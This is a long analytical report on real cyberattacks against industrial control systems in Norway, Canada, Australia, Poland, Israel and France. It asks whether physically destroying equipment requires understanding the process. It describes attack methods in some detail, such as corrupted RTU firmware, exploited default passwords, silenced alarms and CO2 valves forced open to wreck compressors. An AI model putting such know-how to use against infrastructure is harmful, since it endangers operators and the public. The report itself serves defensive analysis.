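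The Norwegian energy outlet Energiteknikk found that the flow barely exceeded the minimum the dam had to release, as cited in *Hackers breach Norwegian dam, open valve at full capacity* (Dissent, 2025), though some reports described water gushing into the river. The river was well below flood level, according to Water Power Magazine, and nobody reported injuries or damage. The dam serves fisheries and, according to The Record, is not part of the power grid.

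The intruders gave the most extreme command available to them, but its effect depended on the size of the valve and the state of the river, and they may not have known either. The same command could have been dangerous at a larger dam above a village, or during a flood, so the lack of harm reflects the conditions at Risevatnet more than the limits of the method.

In August 2025 Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's security service, publicly linked the attack to pro-Russian hackers. She said such hackers "don't necessarily aim to cause damage" but want to show what they can do, according to Euromaidan Press' *Norway’s domestic intelligence suspects Russian trace in cyber sabotage of dam*. A video had appeared on Telegram on the day of the attack. If the attackers wanted publicity, they had little reason to find out what the water would do downstream.

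### Three altered values in Canada

*Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists*, an alert published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security on 29 October 2025, describes three incidents in which somebody tampered with exposed equipment. The alert omits the victims' names and how long each incident lasted, but the incidents show how much the outcome depends on what the altered value controls.

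At a water facility, intruders changed pressure values, and the community received poorer service. At an oil and gas company, they set off false alarms by manipulating an automated tank gauge. Such a gauge mainly measures the fuel in a tank, so an intruder who controls it can mislead staff but can't pump anything. Intruders who made gauges at American petrol stations display wrong fuel levels in 2026 also caused no physical damage, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT.

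The remaining incident was potentially the most serious. Intruders altered the temperature and humidity levels in a farm's grain-drying silo, which according to the alert could have been unsafe if nobody had caught it in time. Grain rots if it stays damp and can spoil or catch fire if it gets too hot, so even a randomly chosen value might ruin the crop. It is unclear from the alert whether the silo had any independent protection or whether somebody simply looked at it in time.

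### What plant knowledge added at Maroochy, 2000

An older case shows that simple commands can do much more damage when the attacker knows the site. Vitek Boden had worked as a site supervisor for the contractor that installed radio-linked controls at 142 sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia. He left the contractor and applied for a job with the council, which turned him down. Between February and April 2000, he repeatedly sent false commands to the stations by radio, using a laptop and the same type of equipment that the system used.

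Pumps failed to run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer. By the usual estimate, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The volume was roughly a ninth of the water released at Bremanger, but the sewage killed marine life and turned a creek black, whereas the Bremanger release only increased the flow of a Norwegian river. A Queensland court sent Boden to prison for two years.

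Boden's manipulation of the process was as simple as CARR's at Muleshoe, but his experience gave him other advantages. He knew how the stations identified themselves to one another, so he could pose as one, and he knew which alarms to suppress. The system was also new, and engineers spent weeks looking for installation faults before they concluded that somebody was interfering with it. Boden kept returning for more than two months, whereas the hacktivists at Muleshoe lost control of the pumps within the hour.

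Boden's knowledge is also better established than that of most attackers, because it is known from his employment history and doesn't have to be inferred from the damage he did. Still, the losses of pressure and flooding at American utilities in 2026 suggest that a lucky outsider could also cause a sewage spill. Plant knowledge let Boden cause spills repeatedly and stay hidden. There is no evidence from Maroochy on whether he could have destroyed the pumps.

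### How skilled the pro-Russian groups are

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued a joint advisory on CARR and three related groups: NoName057(16), Z-Pentest and Sector16. The groups look online for operator screens that anyone can reach remotely, guess the password if there is one, and change whatever the screen lets them change while recording a video. The agencies say the groups mean to cause physical damage but "cannot accurately anticipate actual impact".

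According to the advisory, the groups research the company that owns a device only after they have broken in and disconnected, and they frequently name the wrong victim when they boast about the attack. People who don't know whose equipment they have altered can't have studied the plant beforehand. This is particularly good evidence of how little the groups know about their targets, because it doesn't depend on how well the attacks worked.

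The groups want notoriety, and they regularly invent or inflate their successes, which distorts any count based on their own posts. For example, they claim to have switched off operator screens that the operators may have switched off themselves in response to the intrusion. Victims most often reported temporarily losing their view of the process and having to run it by hand. The agencies knew of no injuries but noted that some targets were factories with people inside.

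The official assessment had nonetheless become more serious. CISA's May 2024 fact sheet, *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity*, said that the attacks appeared mostly limited to "nuisance effects", but warned that the attackers could pose physical threats to insecure sites. The December 2025 advisory reports actual physical damage but doesn't list what broke. The costs to victims it mentions are hiring a programmer to restore a controller, lost working time and network repairs, most of which would count here as costs of disruption.

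A Kaspersky ICS CERT overview mentions a more clear-cut loss, a cyber incident that ruptured a main pipeline in the Danish town of Køge, but doesn't say what the intruders changed. It also reports that built-in protection stopped hackers from disrupting a Swedish thermal power plant in spring 2025. The Swedish minister who announced this may have meant either a physical safeguard or a well-defended network, so the case is weak evidence that relief valves and cut-outs help.

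### What the arrests revealed

Alongside the advisory, the US Justice Department announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a 33-year-old Ukrainian, for her alleged roles in CARR and NoName057(16). She pleaded not guilty to both, and the court scheduled the CARR trial for April 2026. The Record's *Spain arrests alleged supporter of pro-Russian hacktivist groups after FBI tip* reports that Spanish police arrested a man in Palencia in March 2026 and accuse him of helping a Ukrainian hacker linked to CARR flee to Russia through Poland and Belarus.

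These cases changed the understanding of who the hacktivists were more than of what they knew. CARR had presented itself as a group of volunteers, but American officials say that one of its members used an online name associated with at least one officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to SecurityWeek. According to the December advisory, GRU unit 74455 probably supported CARR's creation, and people suspected of belonging to the unit probably paid for some of the group's tools. American prosecutors had earlier charged officers of the same unit over the 2016 attack on the Kyiv substation.

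CARR therefore had a sponsor with experience of attacking industrial equipment. But the agencies describe the GRU supporting CARR in flooding websites with traffic, and they have published no evidence that it taught CARR any engineering. By late September 2024, CARR's administrators were dissatisfied enough with the GRU's support to set up Z-Pentest without it. The GRU may have been content with cheap, deniable publicity, or it may not have wanted to share its expertise with people who filmed their attacks.

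The indictment also describes more harm than the group's victims had generally reported. According to the EPA's account of the indictment, CARR's attacks on water systems in several states damaged controls and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water, so Muleshoe was only part of the total. In November 2024 the group allegedly attacked a meat plant near Los Angeles and switched off the refrigeration. More than 2,000 pounds of meat spoiled, ammonia leaked, and the plant had to evacuate for over four hours, according to California Insider's *Ukrainian National Charged in Los Angeles With Computer Hacking*. Officials put the loss at no less than $5,000, which probably reflects the threshold in the federal computer-crime law more than the full cost.

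If the allegations are true, the meat plant is a clear example of damage that required very little process comprehension, since everyone knows that meat spoils without refrigeration. The cause of the leak of ammonia, a toxic gas that large refrigeration plants use as a coolant, is less clear. Pressure can rise in a cooling system that has stopped, and a relief valve may then release gas to keep the pipes from bursting. The leak could equally have come from a worn seal or from some other change the intruders made, and the public accounts don't explain it. Nothing suggests that the attackers foresaw it.

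An indictment is only an accusation, and CARR's claims about its own attacks are unreliable. But discarded meat and an evacuated factory leave records that don't depend on a Telegram video. The case is therefore strong evidence that attackers can make a plant lose goods without understanding its process. It doesn't show whether such attackers could deliberately wreck the compressors that kept the meat cold.

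## Controllers disabled at Polish energy plants, December 2025

The hacktivists mostly altered settings that the owners could restore. On 29 December 2025, more capable attackers ruined control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. On the same day, they tried to erase the data on computers at a large heat and power plant and at a manufacturer, and they stopped a turbine at a smaller heating plant. No customer lost electricity or heat.

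Most of the evidence comes from two reports by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026, covers the farms, the larger plant and the manufacturer. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published on 8 August, covers the smaller plant. The attacks happened during a period of frost and snowstorms, and the first report compares them to arson.

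### The wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm delivers its electricity through a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to suit the regional grid. The substation is normally unstaffed. The regional grid operator monitors it through a remote terminal unit (RTU), a controller that sends readings to the operator's control room and passes on commands from it.

Every farm had a device that served as both a firewall and a gateway for remote maintenance, and the attackers got in through it. Its login page was open to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers got past it, because the attackers erased these devices at the end. Some of the devices had contained serious software flaws for long periods. The industry also often uses the same account and password at several sites, so one stolen password may have given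 the attackers access to many farms.

Much of the equipment inside still had factory-set passwords. At most farms the attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto RTUs made by Hitachi, which then kept restarting and never ran. At farms with RTUs from another manufacturer, Mikronika, they deleted the RTUs' files. In two cases they deleted files that protective relays needed, and the relays shut down and could not restart. They also ran DynoWiper, malware that destroys data, on the computers behind some of the operator screens. At every farm they reset the small converters that connect older equipment to the network, then changed the converters' passwords and addresses. Intruders did much the same to controllers at American water utilities seven months later.

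The attack was at least partly automated, and not very thorough. It worked through the devices in each part of a network in order, and if it failed on one, it did not try the rest. Operator computers with a non-standard password survived. Some of the Hitachi units could have checked whether new firmware came from the manufacturer, but nobody had switched that check on.

### Why the farms kept generating

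With the RTUs out of action, the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating because each wind turbine has its own controls, separate from the RTU, and the breaker between the farm and the grid stays closed until something opens it. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* cites Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, as saying that most industrial devices carry on in their last known state when they lose communications. Exceptions include some American pumping stations. A wind farm designed to disconnect itself when it lost contact would have stopped generating.

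To cut off the farms, the attackers would have had to open the breakers. CERT Polska thinks they had enough access to put generation at risk. But customers might not have noticed even if the breakers had been opened, because these substations connect generators to the grid, and other power stations make up the difference when a wind farm is lost. According to CERT Polska, analyses indicate that losing all 30 farms at once would not have made the Polish grid unstable at that time. In Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, by contrast, intruders opened breakers that carried power towards consumers.

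ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* estimates the affected capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, or about 5 per cent of the country's output. If that is right, the farms together could generate about as much as one large nuclear reactor, and grid operators keep reserves for a loss of that size. The attackers would have needed many more farms, or a day when reserves were already low, to cause a blackout this way.

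Polish politicians contradicted one another about the danger. Notes from Poland reported that the government said the country had come "very close to a blackout". Polskie Radio reported that Prime Minister Donald Tusk then said a blackout "was never on the table". CERT Polska's analysis supports Tusk's statement.

### The larger plant and the manufacturer

A combined heat and power plant generates electricity and uses the remaining heat to warm buildings. The larger of the two plants supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Intruders were in its network by the spring of 2025. Up to July they took screenshots, looked through computers that mostly had "scada" in their names, and copied the database of user accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people carried out the attack in December, but it found the same interest in industrial systems in both cases.

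On 29 December the attackers sent DynoWiper to computers across the plant's network. Security software from the Slovak company ESET stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The attackers changed the program and tried again (twice, according to ESET). They also overwrote parts of the disks of at least one server.

ESET found nothing in DynoWiper aimed at industrial equipment. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* reports that DynoWiper targeted office systems that staff would have used to recover from an outage. Erasing them would make sense as a follow-up to an attack that cut off heat or power, but neither CERT Polska nor ESET describes such an attack at this plant. The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says* reports that, according to Polish officials, a successful attack could have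 cut off electricity to as many as half a million people. That figure is close to the plant's number of heat customers. It would hold only if the plant could not have run without the erased computers, which no public document shows.

The manufacturer had no connection with the energy companies. Someone had stolen its firewall configuration and posted it on a criminal forum, so the attackers probably chose it only because it was an easy target. They used a different wiper there, and CERT Polska thinks a large language model wrote much of it. They also used stolen passwords to get into the victims' cloud accounts, where they looked for emails and files about industrial control systems and the modernisation of industrial networks.

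### The smaller plant

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. On the morning of 29 December, its steam turbine stopped, and so did the system that purifies water for use in the plant. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake, so they reported the failure for information only. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated anyway. The investigation took more than three months.

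Investigators used the plant's logs to trace the attackers to a WAGO PLC with a built-in cellular modem. The attackers had worked from this controller and then ruined it. Specialists examined it in a laboratory and recovered nothing. The controller had not been exposed to the internet. Its SIM card connected it to a private mobile network, which the regional grid company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. The network was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but it let any device on it contact any other.

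The attackers had entered that network through a cellular router at one of the wind farms. They began searching it on 18 December and found the WAGO controller, which still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's control network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. It found that such networks were often set up the same way in Poland and believes this is also true abroad.

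The attackers then explored the plant for a week. They failed to get into its firewall, but on Christmas Day they connected to three Siemens controllers. At about 5.30 a.m. on 29 December they returned and opened the plant's supervisory display. They stopped several Siemens controllers one after another and locked them with a password, returning to the display in between. They also disabled ten pieces of network equipment.

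Staff began the recovery at about 7.30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded backup copies of the programs. The attackers stayed until about 10.10 a.m., looked at the display one last time and then ruined the WAGO controller, apparently to hide how they had got in.

The recovery was quick enough that customers kept their heat. CERT Polska doesn't explain how the heat supply continued in the meantime, but a district heating network contains a lot of hot water, and many plants can send steam around a stopped turbine to keep heating the water. A plant can also usually run for a while on purified water from its tanks. A stoppage of several days would have been much more dangerous. Without the staff's backups, somebody would have had to rewrite the programs in midwinter.

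### Destroying a controller and destroying a machine

The harm to a controller was a poor guide to the harm to the process it served.

| Equipment | Condition after the attack | Effect on the physical process |
|---|---|---|
| RTUs at the wind and solar farms | Disabled, some of them beyond repair on site | None, although the grid companies lost contact with the farms |
| Siemens controllers at the smaller plant | Stopped and locked, but recoverable | The turbine and the water treatment stopped for a short time |
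| WAGO controller at the smaller plant | Ruined | None reported |
| Computers at the larger plant | Some data overwritten | None reported |

Destroying a controller can leave the equipment it controls intact, and whether that equipment keeps running depends on what it does without a signal. The RTUs in Poland reported on the farms and passed on commands, so the attackers could destroy them without affecting generation. The Siemens controllers ran the turbine and the water treatment, so switching them off stopped both.

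To ruin an RTU with corrupted firmware, an attacker must know how that model accepts new firmware and have a copy to corrupt. The attackers in Poland seem to have got their copy elsewhere, since it was labelled as a version that none of the farms used. The same file would presumably ruin the same model at a waterworks or on a railway, so knowledge of the product is enough to disable it.

Nobody has published a count of the devices that were permanently lost. Phil Tonkin of Dragos told SecurityWeek that a repair method existed for the RTUs, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore "in the field". A workshop might have repaired some of those, but the owner has to install replacements in the meantime, so the loss counts as damage. The Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) overlooks this damage in claiming there were no "negative consequences".

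Damage to control equipment is still best treated as a separate kind of outcome. A technician with a spare can replace an RTU in a day or so, while replacing a large turbine or transformer can take many months. The owners of the Polish farms lost devices to a method that requires no process comprehension. That loss contradicts the damage version of the bottleneck claim if the claim covers all equipment, but not if it covers only goods and machinery.

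Disabling a protective relay can also expose machines to damage, and the attackers in Kyiv in 2016 seem to have counted on this. The attackers in Poland disabled relays in only two cases, and no one has reported any attempt to exploit the loss of protection. They probably disabled the relays only because these, like the other devices, had factory-set passwords.

### Competing attributions

The published attributions all point to Russia but name different groups. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers had used overlapped heavily with those of a group called Static Tundra. According to The Hacker News (2026), analysts link this group to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), and Havex is one of the group's other names. Assante and Lee used Havex as their example of industrial espionage that no known attack had followed. Nobody had publicly tied Static Tundra to a destructive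 attack before.

ESET attributes DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, because it resembles a wiper used in Ukraine a month earlier and spread through the victim's network by a method typical of Sandworm. Sandworm is commonly identified with the GRU unit that American prosecutors blame for the Kyiv attack. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* names Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm, with moderate confidence. CERT Polska considered similar resemblances too general to settle whether Sandworm took part. ESET's attribution covers only the wiper, and ESET suggests that another group may have broken in and then handed over access, which would reconcile its finding with CERT Polska's.

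If Sandworm or Electrum was responsible, ignorance of power grids is unlikely to explain the lack of an outage, because the group had already caused two in Ukraine. Static Tundra has spied on energy companies for years and may have many engineering documents, but it has no known experience of using them to shut anything down. Neither group's history shows what the attackers knew about these particular sites. Even an attacker with experience of Ukrainian substations would have to learn which command opens which breaker at a Polish wind farm.

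Dragos also infers skill from the result, arguing that taking over RTUs at about 30 sites required knowledge of how each was set up, and that the attackers had probably mapped the configurations the sites shared. The attackers did scan some of the networks four days before the attack. But the devices had factory-set passwords, so the attackers may have needed to know little more than the model of each device.

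### Did the attackers try to cause an outage?

Dragos thinks the operation was rushed and opportunistic. It believes Electrum has the skills to do more, but would have needed time to prepare a separate attack for each site. If Dragos is right, the attackers lacked knowledge of the plants rather than general expertise. Some details suggest haste. DynoWiper's files are dated three days before the attack, although such dates are easy to forge, and the attackers rebuilt it on the day of the attack after it failed. Haste is a weaker explanation at the larger plant if the same people carried out the spring intrusion, because they would have had more than nine months to prepare.

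The order of events at the farms suggests that the attackers were not trying to cut off the power. An attacker who wants an outage opens the breakers first and then disables the controls, so that staff can't easily close the breakers again. These attackers wrecked the RTUs while the breakers were closed, and so gave up a means of opening them.

The attackers may not have known how to open breakers through the RTUs, since the commands can differ from site to site. But at some farms they had also got into the computer behind the operator screen, in at least one case three weeks before the attack. If the breakers could be operated from that screen, they were probably labelled on it, and opening one would have taken little expertise. CERT Polska describes these screens only as showing the state of the substation, so they may not have had any controls. Dragos could not tell whether the attackers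 had tried to send operating commands, and the evidence may have been on the erased devices.

It is also possible that the attackers expected the farms to stop generating when the RTUs failed, which would be a failure of process comprehension. That mistake is hard to believe of a group that had already caused two outages in Ukraine, but easier to believe of spies on their first sabotage operation. The attackers probably made no serious attempt to interrupt generation at the farms, though the evidence doesn't show that they could have.

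At the smaller plant, the attackers did try to stop the process, and they succeeded. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* points out that an attacker with this kind of access can shut a plant down with "normal" commands, without exploiting a software flaw. The attackers may have picked out the turbine during their week of exploration or stopped every Siemens controller they could reach. Neither would have required knowing how a turbine works.

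The attackers also connected to two drives, devices that set the speed of electric motors, but CERT Polska could not determine what the attackers did to them. The attackers failed to reach some other drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. Stuxnet showed that an attacker with the right knowledge can use a drive to damage machinery. Nobody has reported such damage at the Polish plant.

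Knowing more about turbines would not by itself have enabled the attackers to keep this one out of action. The staff restarted the plant because they had copies of the controllers' programs and began work within about two hours of the attackers' return. To prolong the outage, the attackers would have had to destroy those copies, ruin the Siemens controllers as they ruined the WAGO one, or break the turbine itself. Only breaking the turbine would have required much knowledge of the physical process, and large steam turbines normally have independent protection against running too fast.

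## Compressors destroyed at an Israeli food plant, May 2026

In May 2026, attackers destroyed three of the compressors that cooled an Israeli food plant's cold rooms and freezers. The attackers in Poland ruined controllers and briefly stopped a turbine, but nobody has reported that they broke any machinery.

Nearly everything known about the attack comes from Profero, the Israeli security company that handled the response and has not named its client. Profero published its report the same month. ThreatCluster's *The War Between Wars* reproduces the report's opening lines, which describe cold rooms warming up and food spoiling. The engineers expected a failed compressor and found that somebody had rewritten the controllers. The fullest summary of the report is *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* in Cooling Post, a refrigeration trade publication.

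### How a refrigeration plant works

A refrigeration plant moves heat from a cold room to the air outside. The refrigerant, which was carbon dioxide (CO2) at this plant, carries the heat around a closed loop of pipes. In the cold room, liquid CO2 boils inside a cooling unit and takes heat from the air, much as evaporating sweat takes heat from the skin. The gas then flows to the compressor, an electric pump that squeezes it to a much higher pressure. Compression also makes the gas hotter than the outside air, so it can release its heat outdoors through a set of pipes called the gas cooler.

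Two valves and a tank complete the loop. The first valve keeps the pressure in the gas cooler high and lets CO2 into the tank, called the receiver, where the lower pressure turns part of it into liquid. The liquid returns to the cold rooms. The second valve sends the remaining gas back to the compressor. Designs vary, but Emerson's *Copeland EazyCool CO2 refrigeration unit application guidelines* list a receiver, a gas cooler valve and a bypass valve among the parts of a commercial unit.

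A compressor can handle only gas, because liquid barely compresses. Suppose the cylinder holds 100 cubic centimetres, and the piston leaves a gap of 4 cubic centimetres at the top of its stroke. As the piston rises, it compresses the gas and then pushes it out through a small outlet valve. If 20 cubic centimetres of liquid come in with the gas, most of the liquid has to leave through the same valve. At 1,500 turns a minute, the piston rises in a fiftieth of a second. If the liquid can't get out in that time, a part such as the outlet valve or the rod that drives the piston breaks. Smaller amounts of liquid can ruin a compressor more slowly by washing the oil off its bearings.

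The plant also has relief valves, which release refrigerant before the pressure can burst a pipe or tank, but they do not keep liquid out of a compressor. Escaping CO2 is itself a hazard, because it has no smell, is heavier than air and collects in low places. Profroid's *QuietCO2OL Series*, a manual for CO2 units, therefore requires a gas detector in the machine room.

### What the attackers changed

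The attackers put remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update on the company's networks. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, the same program could erase data. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), an NPR report that includes an interview with Profero's head, Omri Segev Moyal, reports that the office printers started printing threats one morning. Employees then found the data-erasing code on their computers, and an engineer smelled smoke from the freezers.

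The attackers used the refrigeration controllers' ordinary functions to change setpoints and safety limits, disable alerts and force motorised valves open, without running malware on the controllers. They also changed the login on the central controller, which locked out the engineers who could have reversed these changes. It is unclear how the attackers reached the controllers. Anomali's *Iranian Cyber Operations Enter Most Dangerous Phase* (2026), a security company's blog post, says they had valid credentials, while KJZZ refers to vulnerable devices.

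Profero attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it considers a persona directed by the Iranian state. The name first appeared on Telegram in June 2025, according to FDD's *Israeli Companies Under Attack by Hacktivists With Likely Ties to Iran* (2025). The group posts in Arabic and presents itself as independent, but behaves like known Iranian fronts. It claimed responsibility for the food plant attack, and in October 2026 it released a video of the company's employees finding the printed messages. France has since attributed the attacks on its supermarkets to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to JNS's *Israel’s next cyber test*.

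### Two refrigeration systems in one plant

The plant had an older and a newer refrigeration system, both using CO2. On the older one, the attackers changed only setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits. Engineers corrected the values and had the system running again the same night. Kaspersky ICS CERT thinks these changes would have spoiled the food if the staff had not noticed them.

On the newer system, the attackers also wiped the controller's configuration. The configuration lists which temperature or pressure sensor each input wire comes from, which output starts each compressor, and which outputs drive the valves and fans. Without it, the controller can't run the machines, even if all the hardware works. According to Cooling Post, the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel, compare it with the circuit diagram and define it again in the controller, which took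 days.

The valves that hold the pressure in the gas cooler and the receiver were part of the newer system too. The attackers switched them to manual and left them open. The relief valves then released the CO2 into the atmosphere, and three compressors failed.

Help Net Security calls the wiped controller "a separate case" from the destroyed compressors, probably because Kaspersky's summary describes "one case" and "another case". In Cooling Post's summary, the two cases are the two refrigeration systems at the same plant, and the wiped configuration and the forced valves were both in the newer system.

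The wiped configuration and the broken compressors are different kinds of harm. An attacker who knows the product can wipe its configuration without understanding refrigeration, much as the CyberAv3ngers loaded empty programs onto American water controllers in 2023. The wipe alone would only have disrupted the plant, since the engineers could restore the controller without buying anything. A backup copy would probably have saved them most of that work, as it did at the smaller heating plant in Poland, but it could not have repaired the compressors.

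The comparison with the older system suggests that altered safety limits do not break a compressor in the time it takes engineers to notice. It does not prove that the forced valves made the difference between warm rooms and broken machines, because the two systems differed in other ways. The older one may have had no valves that the attackers could force remotely, the engineers may have reached it sooner, or the attackers may not have finished with it.

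### How the compressors failed

The accounts disagree about what destroyed the compressors and how long the repair took. One of them, the Hebrew article *מתקפת הסייבר על סופרים באירופה החלה בכלל בישראל* in the newspaper Globes (November 2026), also draws on an interview with Moyal.

| Account | How the compressors failed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Post | Forced valves, then release of the CO2; no mention of liquid | Days to rebuild the configuration |
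| Kaspersky ICS CERT | Liquid CO2 entered them | Most of a week, with replacements of a different type |
| KJZZ | They "got overused" and smoked | Over a week, waiting for parts from abroad |
| Globes | Liquid refrigerant flooded them | A week and a half until new compressors arrived |

The differing accounts in KJZZ and Globes both came from the same source, Moyal. They may also describe the same failure. A compressor that has lost its oil to liquid refrigerant can seize, and a motor trying to turn a seized compressor overheats and smokes.

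The compressors may instead have overheated, without any liquid entering them. In many refrigeration compressors, the returning gas cools the motor. Once the relief valves had released the CO2, compressors that kept running would have had little gas to cool them and might have burnt out. An inspection could probably show which happened, because a slug of liquid tends to break valves and rods, while overheating burns the motor's windings. Nobody has published an inspection report. The cause matters because Help Net Security's argument assumes that the attackers meant to flood the compressors with liquid.

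The order of events is also unclear. A controller that has lost its configuration should not be able to start a compressor, so the compressors may have been running before the wipe, or some other control may have kept them running. The attackers reportedly destroyed the controller's records along with other evidence, so the order may be impossible to establish.

It is also unclear why the plant's protective devices did not prevent the damage to the compressors. HeadTopics' *حمله سایبری تخریبی به کارخانه غذایی در سرزمینهای اشغالی*, a Persian summary of Profero's report and a weak source, says that the repair included new valves, filters and pressure relays, which are switches that react when the pressure leaves its normal range. If the plant already had such switches, they may have failed to act because liquid can enter a compressor at normal pressure. They may also have depended on the controller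 to stop the compressors, rather than stopping them independently. The wiped configuration included the fault inputs, through which protective devices report trouble to the controller.

#### One company's evidence

The summaries by Cooling Post, Kaspersky ICS CERT and HeadTopics derive from Profero's report, and Help Net Security relies on Kaspersky and Profero. Ari Ben Am of the intelligence company Telemetry Data Labs told KJZZ that the attackers may have shared tools with the CyberAv3ngers, but he worked from technical details that Profero had given him. Reports also differ on the type of victim, which Globes describes as a food retail chain and KJZZ as a production plant with associated businesses, which might include shops.

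The Israeli government has not publicly confirmed the destruction. Globes reports that the National Cyber Directorate does not address the attack on the compressors. The Directorate's November warning to food companies, as described in Israel National News' *Following cyberattacks in Europe*, cites the attacks on European supermarkets but not the one on the Israeli plant.

Profero's account is still probably right in outline. Profero was at the scene, and it described details that someone making up the story would be unlikely to think of, such as how wires were traced and how two systems recovered at different speeds. The attackers' video supports the claim that they got into the food company's systems, although it can't show what happened inside the compressors. But Profero sells its services to victims of such attacks, so it has a reason to present this one as remarkable. Its judgement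 of the attackers' skill therefore calls for more caution than its description of the broken equipment.

### The case that the attackers understood refrigeration

Kaspersky ICS CERT credits the attackers with understanding, among other things, where the safety functions of modern refrigeration systems are weak. Help Net Security wrote that the scarce knowledge was which valve positions send liquid into a compressor. Anomali wrote of "expert knowledge" of refrigerant physics as early as 26 May.

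Part of this argument is circular because its evidence for the attackers' knowledge is the broken compressors. The better evidence is how well their changes fit together. In the middle of the night, they relaxed the protection thresholds, silenced the alarms, forced the valves that maintain the pressure, and locked out the only people who could reverse the changes. They presumably relaxed the thresholds because they expected the compressors to exceed the original limits.

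The attackers may also have practised on refrigeration before they attacked the plant. KJZZ reports that hackers appear to have targeted a small chain of kosher grocery stores in Israel in March, two months earlier. The evidence is a social media video of a customer handling packages of thawed meat, which shows that a freezer failed, but not why or whether the same people were involved.

But most of the individual changes required no knowledge of refrigeration. Intruders at American water utilities also locked out staff, and in an earlier campaign disabled alarms and shutdown logic. At the food plant, the attackers also relaxed limits and alarms on the older system, but this did not break it. The forced valves are therefore the main evidence that the attackers understood the process.

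### Could somebody have done it without knowing why?

Alternatively, the attackers may have forced open every valve they could find, which would break such a plant whether or not they understood it. According to Kaspersky's summary, they also opened the valves that feed the cooling units, so CO2 circulated freely through the whole system. This fits the alternative explanation fairly well, though an engineer trying to flood the compressors might have done the same. A vandal who set every motorised valve to the same extreme, fully open or fully closed, would have had an even chance of choosing "open".

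Moyal's own description supports the alternative. He told KJZZ that the attackers "tried the simple things" and then bombarded the system with different configurations until they destroyed the compressor. This sounds like trial and error, because an engineer who knew which valves to open would not have needed many attempts. Moyal also said that the attackers went very rapidly from playing with the system to "fully understanding how the configuration works", but understanding a controller's configuration is product knowledge. He believes the speed suggests that the attackers used AI, though an ordinary script can also change settings faster than a person.

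Trial and error has limits in a physical plant. An attacker can change a controller's settings in a moment, but a cold room takes much longer to warm up, so an attacker who makes changes rapidly can't tell which one had which effect. But pressure responds faster, and an attacker who only wants to break something doesn't need to know which change broke it. The method would also attract attention, and might stop the compressors several times before it harmed one. Trial and error was therefore feasible here, but less reliable than knowing what to do.

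The attackers probably knew that forcing those valves would harm the compressors. They chose a food company's refrigeration, prepared a simultaneous attack on its computers, and went further on the newer system than they needed to in order to spoil the food. But this knowledge is basic. Refrigeration technicians learn early on to keep liquid out of a compressor, and manuals and textbooks explain why. An attacker could learn this from a technician or a few evenings of reading, whereas Stuxnet's makers needed details of a secret plant.

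The attackers also may not have needed much knowledge of the plant. A general-purpose PLC may identify a valve only by an output number, but a refrigeration controller usually has menus for compressors, valves and alarm limits, from which an intruder can learn much of what the equipment does. No account mentions that the attackers stole drawings or tested the attack on similar equipment, though they may have done either.

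The lost food and the three compressors clearly count as damage, but whether they also count as engineered destruction depends on how the attackers arrived at those valve positions. If they understood the effect, the case supports the claim that deliberate destruction requires understanding the process, though it suggests that a little understanding can be enough. If they tried configurations until a compressor failed, they broke the machinery on purpose without understanding it. That would contradict the destruction version of the bottleneck claim, under which nobody can do this. The controller's records of which settings the attackers tried, and in what order, would be the best evidence of which happened.

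## Supermarket refrigeration across Europe, October and November 2026

The attackers at the Israeli food plant destroyed three compressors belonging to one company. Five months later, intruders spoiled food at hundreds of French shops in one night, mainly by making freezers defrost for hours. Three weeks after that, somebody used the same method in at least ten other countries.

### The French attack of 11 and 12 October

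The attack took place overnight from Sunday to Monday. Martin's *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (2026) gave an early count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 belonging to Coopérative U. The French government now puts the total at about 700 sites. France has some 10,000 supermarkets, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that the 700 sites also include small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories, so the share of supermarkets affected was a little under 7 per cent.

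The cost is less certain than the number of sites. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) puts the food losses for all the victims at several tens of millions of euros, but Intermarché alone reported losing tens of millions in one day. Either the total is near the upper end of that range, or Intermarché also counted lost sales and repairs.

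At least 15 fires broke out. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that some cabinets went from −27 °C to more than 50 °C, and that sprinklers then caused water damage. Prosecutors in Paris confirmed that the attack had caused fires, but nobody has published a finding on how they started or what burned. The fires affected about 2 per cent of the sites, and the share of cabinets that caught fire must have been far smaller, since a supermarket has many of them. So whether a cabinet burned probably depended more on its design and condition than on what the attackers knew about it.

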